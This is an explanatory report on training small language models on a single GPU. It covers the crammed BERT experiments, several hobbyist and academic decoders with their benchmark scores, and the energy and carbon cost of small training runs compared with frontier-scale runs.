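Each compute budget is the hardware's top speed multiplied by the running time. The A6000 can do at most 154.8 trillion floating-point operations a second, or 13 exaFLOP in a day. By this measure, BERT had about 50 times the budget of the crammed model, and RoBERTa about 1,000 times.

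These figures describe the computing available, and the difference in work done was smaller. BERT's training took a million steps of 256 passages each. If nine tenths of the steps used passages of 128 tokens and the rest 512, as Izsak and colleagues describe, the model processed at most 43 billion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, that took about 28 of the 680 exaFLOP available. On the A6000, the crammed model processed up to 8.7 billion tokens in its day, which took between 7 and 8 exaFLOP. It therefore processed about a fifth as much text as BERT, with about a quarter of the arithmetic. At the power draw of Li's card, a day's run would use about 8 kilowatt-hours.

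### Why model size made little difference

To save time, Geiping and Goldstein tried training smaller models, which process text faster. They also tried many published variations on the Transformer. After a day, nearly all of these models had reached about the same loss. The table gives results for models that differ only in their number of layers, each trained for a day on an A4000. The token totals are the measured speeds multiplied by 24 hours. MNLI, the largest GLUE dataset, tests whether one sentence follows from another.

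| Layers | Tokens per second | Tokens in a day (billions) | Final loss | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 161,034 | 13.9 | 1.94 | 79.1% |
| 8 | 88,652 | 7.7 | 1.84 | 81.2% |
| 12 | 59,346 | 5.1 | 1.85 | 81.7% |
| 16 | 46,431 | 4.0 | 1.84 | 81.8% |
| 24 | 30,455 | 2.6 | 1.97 | 80.8% |

The 24-layer model processed less than a fifth as much text as the 4-layer model and ended with almost the same loss. Across the table, the loss is equivalent to choosing evenly among 6.3 to 7.2 tokens.

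A larger model learns more from each token, but a smaller one processes more tokens in a day, and these two effects nearly cancel. After roughly the first billion tokens, the loss of every design fell along a curve of the same shape, and to reach a given loss, one model needed a fixed multiple of the text another needed. That multiple depended almost entirely on the number of parameters, and hardly at all on whether they sat in many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same pattern in much larger training runs.

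The balance does not hold for very small or very large models. A miniature BERT processed more than a million tokens a second but finished with a loss of 3.51. The large model that Izsak and colleagues had trained on eight GPUs was too slow on one, and finished at 2.37. Substitutes for attention that need less computation did not help, because attention takes up little of the time when passages are only 128 tokens long.

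No choice of model shape or size would therefore produce a large gain. But if progress per token depends only on the number of parameters, a change that speeds up each step without changing that number gives more progress in the same time. Better training text could also help, since the scaling laws hold for a given kind of data.

### What did help

To reduce the computation in each training step, Geiping and Goldstein removed the biases, constants that each layer adds to its results, which take time to compute but make up a tiny share of the parameters. They also had the model predict only the hidden tokens and simplified its final stage. Most of these changes helped very little. Putting the biases back into the ordinary layers slowed training by less than 2% and left the loss at 1.84.

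BERT rescales the numbers at the end of each layer to keep them in a workable range, but the crammed model had to do this at the start. With the rescaling at the end, the loss stuck at 7.54, equivalent to guessing uniformly among nearly 1,900 tokens. Rescaling at the start keeps training stable at the high learning rate that a short run needs.

The learning rate also mattered a great deal. Following Izsak and colleagues, Geiping and Goldstein tied it to the training budget, raising it steadily to a peak and then lowering it to zero by the end of the 24 hours. In one series of runs on the A4000, a higher peak lowered the loss from 2.03 to 1.99, and the new schedule lowered it further to 1.84. Together, the two changes raised MNLI accuracy from 78.8% to 82.1%.

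BERT's recipe also includes dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's values at each step to stop the model from memorising its training text. A crammed model processes each passage once, so it has little chance to memorise anything, and dropout only slows its learning. Turning dropout back on raised the loss from 1.84 to 1.97.

The RTX 2080 Ti could hold only 96 passages at a time, so the program accumulated gradients from 85 of these small batches before each weight update, for an effective batch size of about 8,000. It used smaller batches early in the run, so that the model got more updates while it was improving fastest, and reached the full size 60% of the way through the training time. A batch size of about 2,000 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the larger size did better on MNLI after fine-tuning.

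The last changes were to the training text. Geiping and Goldstein replaced BERT's books and Wikipedia articles with a sample of The Pile, an 800 GB collection of varied text. They removed passages that the tokenizer compressed poorly (more than one token for every four characters), such as leftover web-page code. Then they sorted the rest so that passages with short sentences came first. Together, these changes raised the GLUE average from 78.1 to 80.1. Removing duplicated text did not reliably help.

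Filtering helped most with C4, a collection of web text, raising the average score from 75.9 to 79.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one dataset, CoLA, where the score rose from 16.0 to 44.9.

### The scores

The two versions of the paper give these GLUE averages. Each crammed model and each rival recipe had one day on one card.

| Model | December 2022 | ICML 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fully trained by Google | 80.9 | 81.0 |
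| Crammed model, A6000 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| Crammed model, RTX 2080 Ti | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| Crammed model, A4000 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| Recipe of Izsak and colleagues, A6000 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| BERT's original recipe, A6000 | 52.2 | 54.8 |
| No pretraining | 45.5 | 45.5 |

In the first version, one day of training gave the model 33 of the 35 points that BERT gained from its full pretraining. In the revised version, it gave the model all but about half a point of that gain. Geiping and Goldstein say in the notes to their code that the new code improves results by 1 to 2% for the same budget. The revised recipe also hides 25% of the tokens instead of 15% and uses larger batches.

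Results depend heavily on fitting the recipe to the time available. In the 2023 experiments, BERT's original recipe processed 7.3 billion tokens on the A6000, not far short of the crammed model's 8.7 billion, but scored 26 points less. The original recipe suits a run of a million steps and has barely begun to work after a day. The eight-card recipe did poorly because its large model did not fit well on one card.

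These scores all come from the same procedure, but comparing them with scores from other papers is risky. Devlin and colleagues reported an average of 79.6 for the same BERT. Izsak and colleagues reported 81.5 for it, partly because they first fine-tuned the model on MNLI for three of the datasets. So the 81.1 they reported for their model trained on eight cards does not mean that it was better than the model trained on one card in 2023.

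### The trouble with grammar

The crammed model's weakest result was on CoLA. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, built this dataset from 10,657 English sentences in the linguistics literature, each labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. The score is a correlation, and guessing earns 0. The crammed model scored 44.5 to BERT's 56.5 in the first version of the experiment, and 51.8 to 56.9 in the revised version. Without CoLA, both models average 84.0 in the revised version.

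Geiping and Goldstein suggested two explanations. The fine-tuning settings, which had to be the same for all tasks, might suit CoLA badly, or a model might need to process more text before it does well on grammar. The 2023 scores fit the second explanation, since the model trained on the RTX 2080 Ti processed 4.3 billion tokens and scored 48.3, while the one trained on the A6000 processed 8.7 billion and scored 51.8. The 2022 scores do not fit it, because the slowest card produced the best result.

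The CoLA score also depended heavily on the training text. On the same card and in the same time, it ranged from 16.0 with unfiltered C4 to 54.8 with filtered and sorted books and Wikipedia articles from The Pile. Because the score varies this much, it is hard to tell whether short training limits how well a model learns grammar or whether the test is just very sensitive to details of the training setup.

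### Which changes mattered most

Geiping and Goldstein ran an ablation, undoing one group of changes at a time to measure what each contributed. Restoring BERT's original design lowered the first version's average from 78.6 to 27.7, and restoring its original training settings instead lowered it to 50.2. The new design and the new settings work only together, because the high learning rate needs the earlier rescaling.

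They then undid the changes to BERT's design, text and training settings separately, keeping only the few that a run needs to train properly. In the first version, going back to BERT's design lowered the score by about two points, going back to its text lowered it by about one, and going back to its training settings lowered it by half a point. In the revised version, each of the three lowered it by about two points.

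The order of importance therefore changed within seven months, and the ablation is weak evidence for ranking the three. It does support the conclusion that most of the improvement over BERT's one-day score came from a handful of adjustments that let a short run work at all. The many refinements after that added a few points in total.

### Sixteen times the computing

In the December 2022 version, Geiping and Goldstein also ran the recipe for two days on eight A6000 cards. This came to 208 exaFLOP at peak, 16 times the one-day budget and a little under a third of BERT's. They changed only the length of the learning-rate schedule, even though the model now had to process the training text several times.

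The average rose from 78.6 to 79.8, and to 80.6 without a safeguard that limits the size of each correction. The model matched RoBERTa, which had used far more computing, on MNLI and on film reviews. Sixteen times the computing barely helped on CoLA, where the model scored 42.9, or 46.6 without the safeguard. It also stayed far behind RoBERTa on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 55.2 against 77.3. RoBERTa averaged 85.1 overall.

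The recipe kept working in a run with 16 times the computing budget, which is some reassurance for anyone who wants to test ideas at small scale first, though one such run is little evidence about models thousands of times larger. The larger budget added about two points. The revisions for ICML added nearly as much, 1.8 points, on the same card in the same 24 hours.

### Beyond short classification tasks

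Geiping and Goldstein tested whether the result held on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. They used the same fine-tuning settings and skipped the tasks that needed special preparation. The crammed model averaged 54.2 and BERT 56.6, a wider gap than on GLUE. They had not tuned either model for these tasks, and BERT can score higher with more careful tuning.

The recipe also limits the length of text the model can handle. All its training passages were 128 tokens long, roughly a paragraph, which is enough for GLUE but not for answering questions about a long document. Izsak and colleagues' model had the same limitation, and they suggested, but did not try, a few more hours of training on longer passages.

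Researchers have studied the public BERT for years, including its biases and its behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of text, but Geiping and Goldstein caution that those findings may not apply to a crammed model. They released their best model, which averages 80.7 on GLUE, through Hugging Face's *crammed BERT* page with a warning that it is "untested and unfit for deployment". They had not checked for other effects of filtering and sorting the text.

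The one-day limit has been useful in other fields. In *Cramming Protein Language Model Training in 24 GPU Hours*, Frey, Joren and colleagues trained a 67-million-parameter model on protein sequences, where leading models take hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi trained a spoken language model in a day on one GPU and found that their recipe also gave better results with more computing. They used some synthetic training data, which might break the original rule against using pretrained models.

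The scores show that by 2023 a model trained for a day on one GPU could nearly match a 2018 encoder at classifying short texts. The original experiment did not involve generating text, so measuring how well a decoder would write after the same day of training would require different tests.

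## What one GPU can train today and how far it falls short

In a day, one GPU can train an encoder that classifies short texts nearly as well as BERT. Most of the small models that researchers and hobbyists trained from scratch in 2025 and 2026 are decoders, which generate text, and they are much further behind the models people use every day. The gap depends on the GPU, the training time and the training recipe, which has improved quickly.

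### Li's decoder on six tests

After the first 10 billion tokens, which took 72 hours, Li trained the model on another 3 billion, in passages of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048. Most of this text also came from educational web pages, with some scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and posts from question-and-answer sites. Li's filters rejected more than two thirds of the candidate documents, for faults such as repeated lines or very few distinct words, and removed 23 that overlapped with test questions. Li did not train a matching model on unfiltered text, so it is unclear how much the filtering helped.

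Li then ran the model through six standard tests without showing it any worked examples. ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice questions from school science exams. In HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible of four endings for a short passage. In PIQA it picks the better of two ways to do an everyday task, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two nouns fits a blank. In LAMBADA it has to supply the last word of a passage without being given options, so guessing scores about zero. Li also tested several public models with the same software. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

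| Test | Guessing | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 Small | Li's model | SmolLM-135M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 49.6 | 56.1 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 42.7 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 12.3 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 37.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 68.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |
| Average | 29 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 41.5 | 47.7 |

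Li's model averaged 87% of SmolLM-135M's score after training on about 2% as many tokens. The 87% makes the models look closer than they are, because random guessing would already average about 29. Li's model scored 12.3 points above guessing and SmolLM-135M scored 18.5 above, so Li's model achieved about two thirds of SmolLM-135M's improvement over guessing. Neither model did much better than guessing on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, and almost all of the difference between them comes from the other four tests.

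Li's model has a smaller lead over older models than the averages for Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small suggest. OPT-125M, which Meta released in 2022, averaged 41.0, half a point below Li's model. OPT-125M and GPT-2 Small scored higher than Li's model on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, possibly because Li trained mainly on educational web pages. Li trained each model only once and does not claim that small differences between scores are significant.

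Closing the rest of the gap on one GPU would be slow. SmolLM-135M gained its extra six points with 46 times as many tokens, though its training text was also different. Its successor, SmolLM2-135M, trained on 2 trillion tokens and averaged 49.2. At the speed of Li's first run, training on that much text would take about 20 months. Li later found settings that ran about a quarter faster in short tests, but training would still take more than a year. Hugging Face trained both SmolLM models on 64 H100s.

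### School mathematics

Li also tried to improve the model's mathematics with reinforcement learning, as developers of large reasoning models do, rewarding answers whose final number was right. Li tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

The model solved 24 of the 1,319 test problems (1.82%) before this training, 21 after a first run of reinforcement learning, and 16 (1.21%) after a second run, which allowed longer answers. It solved 21 after fine-tuning on worked solutions without reinforcement learning.

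A drop of eight correct answers could be chance, so the result is better evidence that the method did not help than that it did harm. Li's explanation is that the model almost never solved a problem, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. Poor training settings could also explain the result, as could the checking program, which found an answer in only about 76% of the model's responses in the second run. Li suggests starting from easier problems or from worked solutions by a stronger model, and repeating the experiment with models of 500 million and 1 billion parameters.

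### A model from an 8 GB gaming card

In December 2026, Serbian news sites reported on Lyra-326M, a chat model with 326 million parameters. According to Telegraf's *Dečak iz Srbije u svojoj sobi napravio ono u šta IT giganti* (2026), its developer trained it from scratch on one RTX 3060 Ti, a gaming card with 8 GB of memory, compared with 48 GB on Li's L20. The run covered 6.4 billion tokens in about 180 hours. The developer, who lives in Serbia and gives their age as 14, published the code with detailed documentation and tools for preparing data, fine-tuning the model and chatting with it.

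Memory must have been tight, since by the 16-byte rule a model of this size needs about 5.2 GB, which leaves less than 3 GB for intermediate results. The card still processed about 9,900 tokens a second. By the 6-FLOP rule, the whole run took about 12.5 exaFLOP, nearly a fifth more than all of Li's pretraining.

The two developers used similar amounts of computing but balanced model size and training data differently. Lyra trained on almost exactly 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind's rule recommends, and Li's smaller model trained on about 97.

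Lyra used 57 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost about 1,300 dinars (roughly €11), according to *Koštalo ga je oko 1.300 dinara! 14-godišnji dečak iz Srbije napravio čudo* (2026). The project became widely known when a Japanese user on X wrote that, until they saw Lyra, they had believed only firms with huge capital and tens of thousands of graphics cards could make a language model. Nearly half a million people saw the post within a day, according to *14-godišnjak iz Srbije napravio svoj AI model na samo jednom GPU, internet* (2026).

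One person can make a language model, but its parameter count and training hours do not show how well it writes. Li's scores, from a similar amount of computing, suggest it would perform at about the level of GPT-2 Small. This is only a rough guess because the training text and recipe may be very different.

### GPT-2 in one day on one card

Newer server cards can do much more in the same time. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is about 8,000 lines of code that train a small chat model from start to finish. According to Willison's *nanochat*, written at the project's launch, Karpathy suggested renting a machine with eight H100s for about $24 an hour. Four hours would produce a model that can hold an almost coherent conversation, and 12 hours would produce one slightly better than GPT-2.

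Training time has since fallen. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) lists a version of nanochat with 561 million parameters that reached GPT-2's level after about three hours on eight H100s. The comparison is with the full GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, not the small version that Li tested. The measure is CORE, an average over many language tasks on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and the nanochat model about 0.258. The run took about 24 GPU-hours, so one H100 could do the work in about a day.

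Vergnes trained a larger model, with 3.8 billion parameters, on 65 billion tokens, and it scored 0.384. The run took 43 hours on eight rented B200s and cost $998. A single B200 could do the same 344 GPU-hours of work in a little over two weeks. The model would fit in its 180 GB of memory, since training needs about 62 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

The B200 is not a desktop card, and several independent developers combine a card they own with rented ones. Vergnes debugged the code on an RTX 5090 before moving to the B200s. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) trained small versions of a model on a home computer with a 16 GB card, then rented GPUs for the final 340-million-parameter version, which would have "taken forever" on the home machine. The whole project cost about $80.

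Training can also pass from one person to the next, because each step needs only the results of the step before. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a group whose members took turns, so that only one GPU was working at any time. They spent $180 to $260 training a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the 2.7 billion parameters. On five of seven tests, it beat ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens. But all the models were trained on very little text, just 5.4 billion tokens, or two per parameter.

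### Repeating older recipes

Training GPT-2 in a day requires a fast server GPU and a recipe that Karpathy and others tuned for speed. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that repeating older recipes unchanged on 2024 hardware takes much longer. The table lists their estimates, in days, for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B alongside those for other models and for a machine with eight GPUs.

| Model | One RTX 3090 | One H100 | Eight H100s |
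|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 41 | 7 | 1 |
| Pythia-410M | 151 | 25 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 370 | 34 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,515 | 166 | 15 |
| RoBERTa | 1,070 | 175 | 23 |

On a gaming card, even the smallest model takes six weeks to train, and the largest takes over four years. The academics surveyed could typically use GPUs for only days at a time. An H100 makes the smallest Pythia model feasible for a researcher willing to wait, but a model of about 3 billion parameters still takes more than five months.

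The RTX 3090, a gaming card, is limited by its memory as well as its speed. Two of them would train Pythia-1B in 109 days, more than three times as fast as one. Splitting the model weights and optimizer states between two cards leaves more memory on each for training data, and the larger batches use the GPUs more fully. On A100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, a second card only halves the time.

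The times in the table are for repeating a published experiment exactly, and a better training recipe can reach the same quality sooner. Li's model scored higher than Pythia-160M on all six tests, although the margin on WinoGrande was negligible. Most of its training took three days on an L20, a much slower card than the H100, which would need a week to train Pythia-160M. Better training text probably explains much of the improvement, along with a newer design that has more and narrower layers, but Li's comparison cannot separate the two effects.

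### Two billion parameters on gaming cards

Puro-2B is the most ambitious of these projects on consumer hardware. Luo and colleagues released it in August 2026 and compared it with Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. A version that cost about $4,400 in computing had a higher average score than Qwen2-1.5B across 15 tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. Their best version cost about $6,900 and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the next generation.

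| | Cheaper version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 24 cards for 10.4 days | The same |
| Second phase | 96 cards for 3.6 days | 96 cards for 7.2 days |
| Tokens | 919 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 14,262 | 22,514 |
| Computing cost | $4,370 | $6,890 |
| Equivalent time on one card | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |

Training on one card would probably take even longer than 2.6 years. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters needs about 32 GB of memory. That is all an RTX 5090 has, so a single card would have to use slower, memory-saving methods.

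Each of Luo and colleagues' cards processed about 17,000 tokens a second. If a single RTX 5090 could sustain that rate with the same recipe, it would take about 27 days to train a model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the about 700 used for Puro-2B.

Three of the savings behind the low price would also help someone with one card. The first is lower-precision arithmetic. Most training uses 16-bit numbers, but the RTX 5090's generation of chips can also multiply numbers in an 8-bit format called FP8. Luo and colleagues used FP8 for the large multiplications that take up most of the time. They kept the weights and the optimizer's records at higher precision, because a small correction can vanish when rounded to 8 bits. Each token then took less time, and the models were about as good as those trained at 16 bits.

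Luo and colleagues also switched the optimizer to MuonH, an extension of the recent method Muon. For many of a Transformer's weight matrices, doubling every entry barely changes the output, because mainly the proportions between entries matter. If the entries grow during training, an update of the same size changes those proportions less, so the model learns more slowly than the learning rate suggests. MuonH scales each of these matrices back to its starting magnitude after every step, so the learning-rate schedule controls how fast the model actually learns.

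The order of the text also made a large difference. Many public datasets include a quality score for each document. In the second phase, Luo and colleagues sorted such datasets from low scores to high and cut them into chunks, so that the model saw the better text later. A standard schedule would have lowered the learning rate towards zero as this text arrived, and the model would have learned little from it. So they held the rate constant for the last stretch and averaged the weights from six points along the way, which smooths out the noise that a falling rate normally removes.

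The paper estimates the savings from this ordering using a curve it calls the Puro Cost Scaling Law, which predicts the average score on the 15 tests from the cost of training. It fitted the curve to runs that continued from the same first phase with different amounts of randomly ordered text. By this curve, matching the best version's score with randomly ordered text would cost 2.4 times as much, or about $16,500. Matching the score from sorting alone, without the constant rate and the averaging, would cost 1.65 times as much.

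Both factors need some caution. The longest run with random ordering used the same 1.4 trillion tokens as the best version, so the $16,500 is well beyond the budgets tested. The curve also has limited use for small budgets, because every run behind it includes the first phase, which alone cost $1,840 and would take about 250 days on one card. Someone planning a month on a single RTX 5090 would have to extrapolate far below the data.

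The price is the GPU-hours of active training multiplied by an hourly rate of about 31 cents per card. It excludes the small experiments Luo and colleagues ran to choose the training text, the comparisons of recipes, and staff time. It also assumes that the cards can be rented at that rate. At the prices Tom's Hardware found in September 2026, the 24 cards used in the first phase would cost between $156,000 and $228,000 to buy. An owner would have to rent out each card continuously at 31 cents an hour for about two and a half to three and a half years to recover its price, before paying for electricity.

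### What such models are good for

These training runs are far smaller than those at the frontier. *Dobrodošli u AGI eru* (Momčilović, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics chips. Even if each chip were no faster than a gaming card, that many would complete Puro-2B's 22,514 GPU-hours in under 14 minutes and the 72 hours of Li's first phase in under three seconds.

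People mostly train small models for reasons other than competing with GPT-6. For Constantin and Vergnes, much of the point was to learn how training works by doing all of it. Others want to run experiments. The developer of *JarvisLM-350M* trained two decoders of 354 million and 316 million parameters on one H200, with the same 5.5 billion tokens, random seed and learning-rate schedule. The second has a newer form of attention, a different optimizer and averaged weights. Comparing the two can show whether these changes help as a group, but finding out which ones matter would take more runs of the same size.

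Luo and colleagues' comparison of data orderings is more informative because they checked whether the difference remained after fine-tuning. The model trained on sorted text still did better on GSM8K in repeated runs.

Small models also suit people who want to control the training data. Constantin used only English texts from before 1900, to keep later knowledge out of the model. *serblo 125m*, a 125-million-parameter model for Serbian and its close relatives, was trained on 70.8 billion tokens for about $230 in H100 time. Its developer built a vocabulary for these languages that encodes Serbian text in 43% fewer tokens than GPT-2's, so each pass through the model covers more text. The model writes fluent Serbian in several styles, from news to recipes, and others can fine-tune it for their own tasks.

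A model trained on one GPU can also handle narrow tasks with a short input and a fixed set of answers, as the crammed encoders showed on GLUE. The speech model that Maimon, Elmakies and Adi trained in one day suggests that the approach extends beyond written text.

The decoders trained on one GPU are a poor choice for tasks that depend on factual knowledge or reasoning through several steps. The developer describes *serblo 125m* as neither a knowledge base nor a competitive assistant. Li's model solves fewer than 2 in 100 school mathematics problems and does little better than guessing on the harder science questions. Li has not tested its safety to the standard that public use would need. Li also warns that it can write fluent but wrong text and that nobody should rely on it for decisions with serious consequences.

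## Energy and carbon of a small training run compared with a large one

Training a model on one GPU uses far less electricity than training a large model, though the smaller model can do far less. The difference in electricity use depends on how much power each GPU draws, how long it runs, and what other equipment has to run alongside it.

### The calculation

Two formulas give the energy and the carbon:

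energy = GPU power × hours × server overhead × PUE

carbon = energy × carbon intensity

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, estimated the energy use and carbon emissions of Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They recorded the GPUs' power draw at intervals of less than a second and multiplied it by 1.74 for server overhead, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, and by a PUE of 1.2. Server overhead is the electricity used by everything in the computer room except the GPUs, such as ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. With both factors applied, each kilowatt-hour used by the GPUs counts as about 2.09 at the data centre. The local power company in Texas gave a carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour.

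These factors describe a building full of H100s and fit a desktop computer only roughly. A desktop has no cooling plant, but the rest of the computer draws power to support just one card. As a rough check, training the Serbian chat model Lyra-326M used 57 kilowatt-hours over 180 hours, an average of 317 watts, on a card that NVIDIA rates at 200 watts. If the 57 kilowatt-hours cover the whole machine and the card ran at its rating, the rest of the computer added about 58% to the card's energy use, compared with 109% for the Texas factors. The factors therefore probably overstate what a desktop uses. The table below still applies them to every run so that all runs are compared on the same basis.

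| Run | GPU-hours | Power per card | Energy at the cards | Energy with overhead | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crammed encoder, RTX 2080 Ti | 24 | 250 W (rated) | 6.0 kWh | 12.5 kWh | 4.2 kg |
| Crammed encoder, A6000 | 24 | 300 W (rated) | 7.2 kWh | 15 kWh | 5.0 kg |
| Li's decoder, first 10 billion tokens | 72 | 350 W (measured) | 25 kWh | 53 kWh | 17 kg |
| Puro-2B, best version | 22,514 | 575 W (rated) | 12.9 MWh | 27 MWh | 9.0 tonnes |
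| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | 234,475 | 621 W (measured) | 146 MWh | 304 MWh | 101 tonnes |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1,050,287 | 649 W (measured) | 681 MWh | 1,423 MWh | 472 tonnes |

Pretraining Olmo 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 27,000 times as much electricity as the first 10 billion tokens of Li's run. Training Puro-2B on gaming cards took about 500 times as much as Li's run.

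### How reliable the figures are

The table's figures based on rated power are probably a little too high. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 rated at 700 watts drew just over 600 during training, and just over 100 whenever the program paused to save a copy of the model. If the RTX 5090s behaved the same way, Puro-2B used perhaps 10 to 15% less electricity than the table shows.

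Li gives roughly 2.0 watt-hours per million tokens, which would make 20 kilowatt-hours for 10 billion tokens, not 25. Li's figure matches the best speed reached in later short tests with different settings, rather than the average speed of the run. At the run's average of 38,541 tokens a second, a card drawing 350 watts needs 26 seconds and about 2.5 watt-hours for a million tokens. At the 49,119 tokens a second reached in the tests, it needs about 20 seconds and 2.0 watt-hours. Li's figure also covers only the card and leaves out the rest of the computer, cooling, failed runs and idle time.

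Software meters also have errors. Many researchers use CodeCarbon, a free program that reads the power sensors in the GPU and processor. *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026) warns that CodeCarbon tends to underestimate energy, and supplements it with an online calculator that uses the hardware's specifications and gives estimates closer to a physical power meter's readings. Someone training on a desktop can avoid the problem by using a wall-socket power meter.

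*Assessing the carbon footprint of language models* (2025), a study from Graz University of Technology in Austria, examined the energy that two small models, TinyLlama and nanoGPT, used in training and on tasks. It found that benchmarks and papers rarely report energy consumption and called for a common way of evaluating it. It also concluded that small models have potential for selected uses where resources are limited.

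### Small models with long training runs

The best measurements for small models come from Morrison and colleagues (2025), who trained a series of them on H100s in the same Texas data centre. Their totals include the GPUs and data-centre overhead (PUE) but not the other server equipment, so the last column below shows them multiplied by 1.74 to match the earlier table.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Energy, GPUs and PUE | Energy with server overhead |
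|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.7 trillion | 0.8 MWh | 1.4 MWh |
| 60 million | 1.7 trillion | 1.2 MWh | 2.1 MWh |
| 150 million | 1.7 trillion | 2.4 MWh | 4.2 MWh |
| 300 million | 1.7 trillion | 5 MWh | 8.7 MWh |
| 700 million | 1.7 trillion | 8 MWh | 14 MWh |
| 1 billion | 3 trillion | 30 MWh | 52 MWh |

The 150-million-parameter model is close in size to Li's, but training it used about 80 times as much electricity because it processed 170 times as many tokens. Training a small model for as long as a large one can use more electricity than a household uses in several months.

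Energy use also falls more slowly than model size. The smallest model in the table has a thirty-fifth as many parameters as the 700-million-parameter model but used a tenth of the electricity. A very small model probably leaves much of an H100 idle, but the chip still draws a good deal of power.

Models with the same number of parameters can also have very different emissions, so a small model did not necessarily take little electricity to produce. Morrison and colleagues list 10 tonnes for their own model with 1 billion parameters and 107 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The two developers did not count emissions in exactly the same way, but that alone cannot explain a tenfold gap.

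### Frontier runs

Olmo 3 32B is large for a model whose developers publish everything, but the leading companies train much larger ones. These companies do not usually document the energy used in training, as Morrison and colleagues note, so outsiders have to estimate it.

GPT-6 Astra was reportedly trained on 100,000 or more chips. If each chip drew as much power as an H100 did in the Olmo run, with the same overhead, the cluster would draw about 136 megawatts. In less than 11 hours it would use as much electricity as the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B. In 90 days it would use about 290 gigawatt-hours, more than five million times as much as Li's run. These figures show only the likely order of magnitude, because newer chips draw more power than an H100 and the run may have been shorter or longer than the assumed 90 days.

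### Where the saving comes from

Li's run used little electricity because it did little arithmetic. Olmo 3 32B has about 240 times as many parameters as Li's model and processed 600 times as many tokens. Olmo's pretraining took about 1.15 million exaFLOP by the 6-FLOP rule, about 143,000 times the 8 exaFLOP of Li's run.

The Olmo run used 27,000 times as much electricity as Li's run, a smaller ratio than that of their operations, so each operation in Li's run used about five times as much energy. Counting attention reduces this difference to about four times, because attention adds proportionally more work to a small model than to a large one.

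The gap comes from the H100s being much better chips, not from Li's card sitting idle. Each H100 in the Olmo run did about ten times as much arithmetic per second as Li's L20 for less than twice the power. Li estimates that the L20 reached about half of its peak speed in the fastest tests, and the slower main run would have reached about 40%. The H100s averaged about 305 trillion operations a second by the 6-FLOP rule, which is less than a third of their peak.

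A single GPU has the advantage of never waiting for other cards. Luo and colleagues measured the effect of this delay when they expanded their cluster during the training of Puro-2B. Each card sustained 238 trillion operations a second in a cluster of 24 and 192 trillion in a cluster of 96, because the cards spent more of each step exchanging corrections to the model's weights. The loss of about a fifth per card is much smaller than the difference between an L20 and an H100.

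The 27,000-fold energy saving over pretraining Olmo 3 32B is mostly hypothetical, because someone with one GPU would not have pretrained that model. A researcher who trains for 10 billion tokens instead of running the Allen Institute's 150-million-parameter recipe saves about 4 megawatt-hours. If the researcher could have answered the same question with a downloaded model, the training run adds 53 kilowatt-hours.

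### Energy efficiency of consumer and data-centre cards

Chip efficiency is usually measured in operations per joule, the energy of one watt for one second. Luo and colleagues list the peak speed and rated power of four NVIDIA cards. Dividing speed by power gives each card's peak efficiency, shown below in billions of operations per joule.

| Card | Class | Rated power | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
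|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Consumer | 575 W | 364 | 729 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation | 600 W | 840 | 1,679 |
| A100 | Data centre | 400 W | 780 | not supported |
| H200 | Data centre | 700 W | 1,414 | 2,827 |

The RTX 5090 does about a quarter as much arithmetic per joule as the H200, and less than half as much as the A100, which is two chip generations older than the RTX 5090. This is partly because NVIDIA limits the RTX 5090's matrix units to half their full speed at the precision that training normally needs. But at 31 cents an hour, against $4.00 for an H200, the RTX 5090 does about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

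Good software closes much of the gap between gaming cards and H100s. By the 6-FLOP rule and at rated power, the RTX 5090s that trained Puro-2B did about 360 billion operations per joule, compared with about 470 billion for the H100s in the Olmo run and about 90 billion for Li's L20. The gaming cards came close to the H100s because 72% of the computation used 8-bit arithmetic and because Luo and colleagues adjusted the program until the cards reached about 73% of their peak in the first phase. Few people training one model at home will put in that much work.

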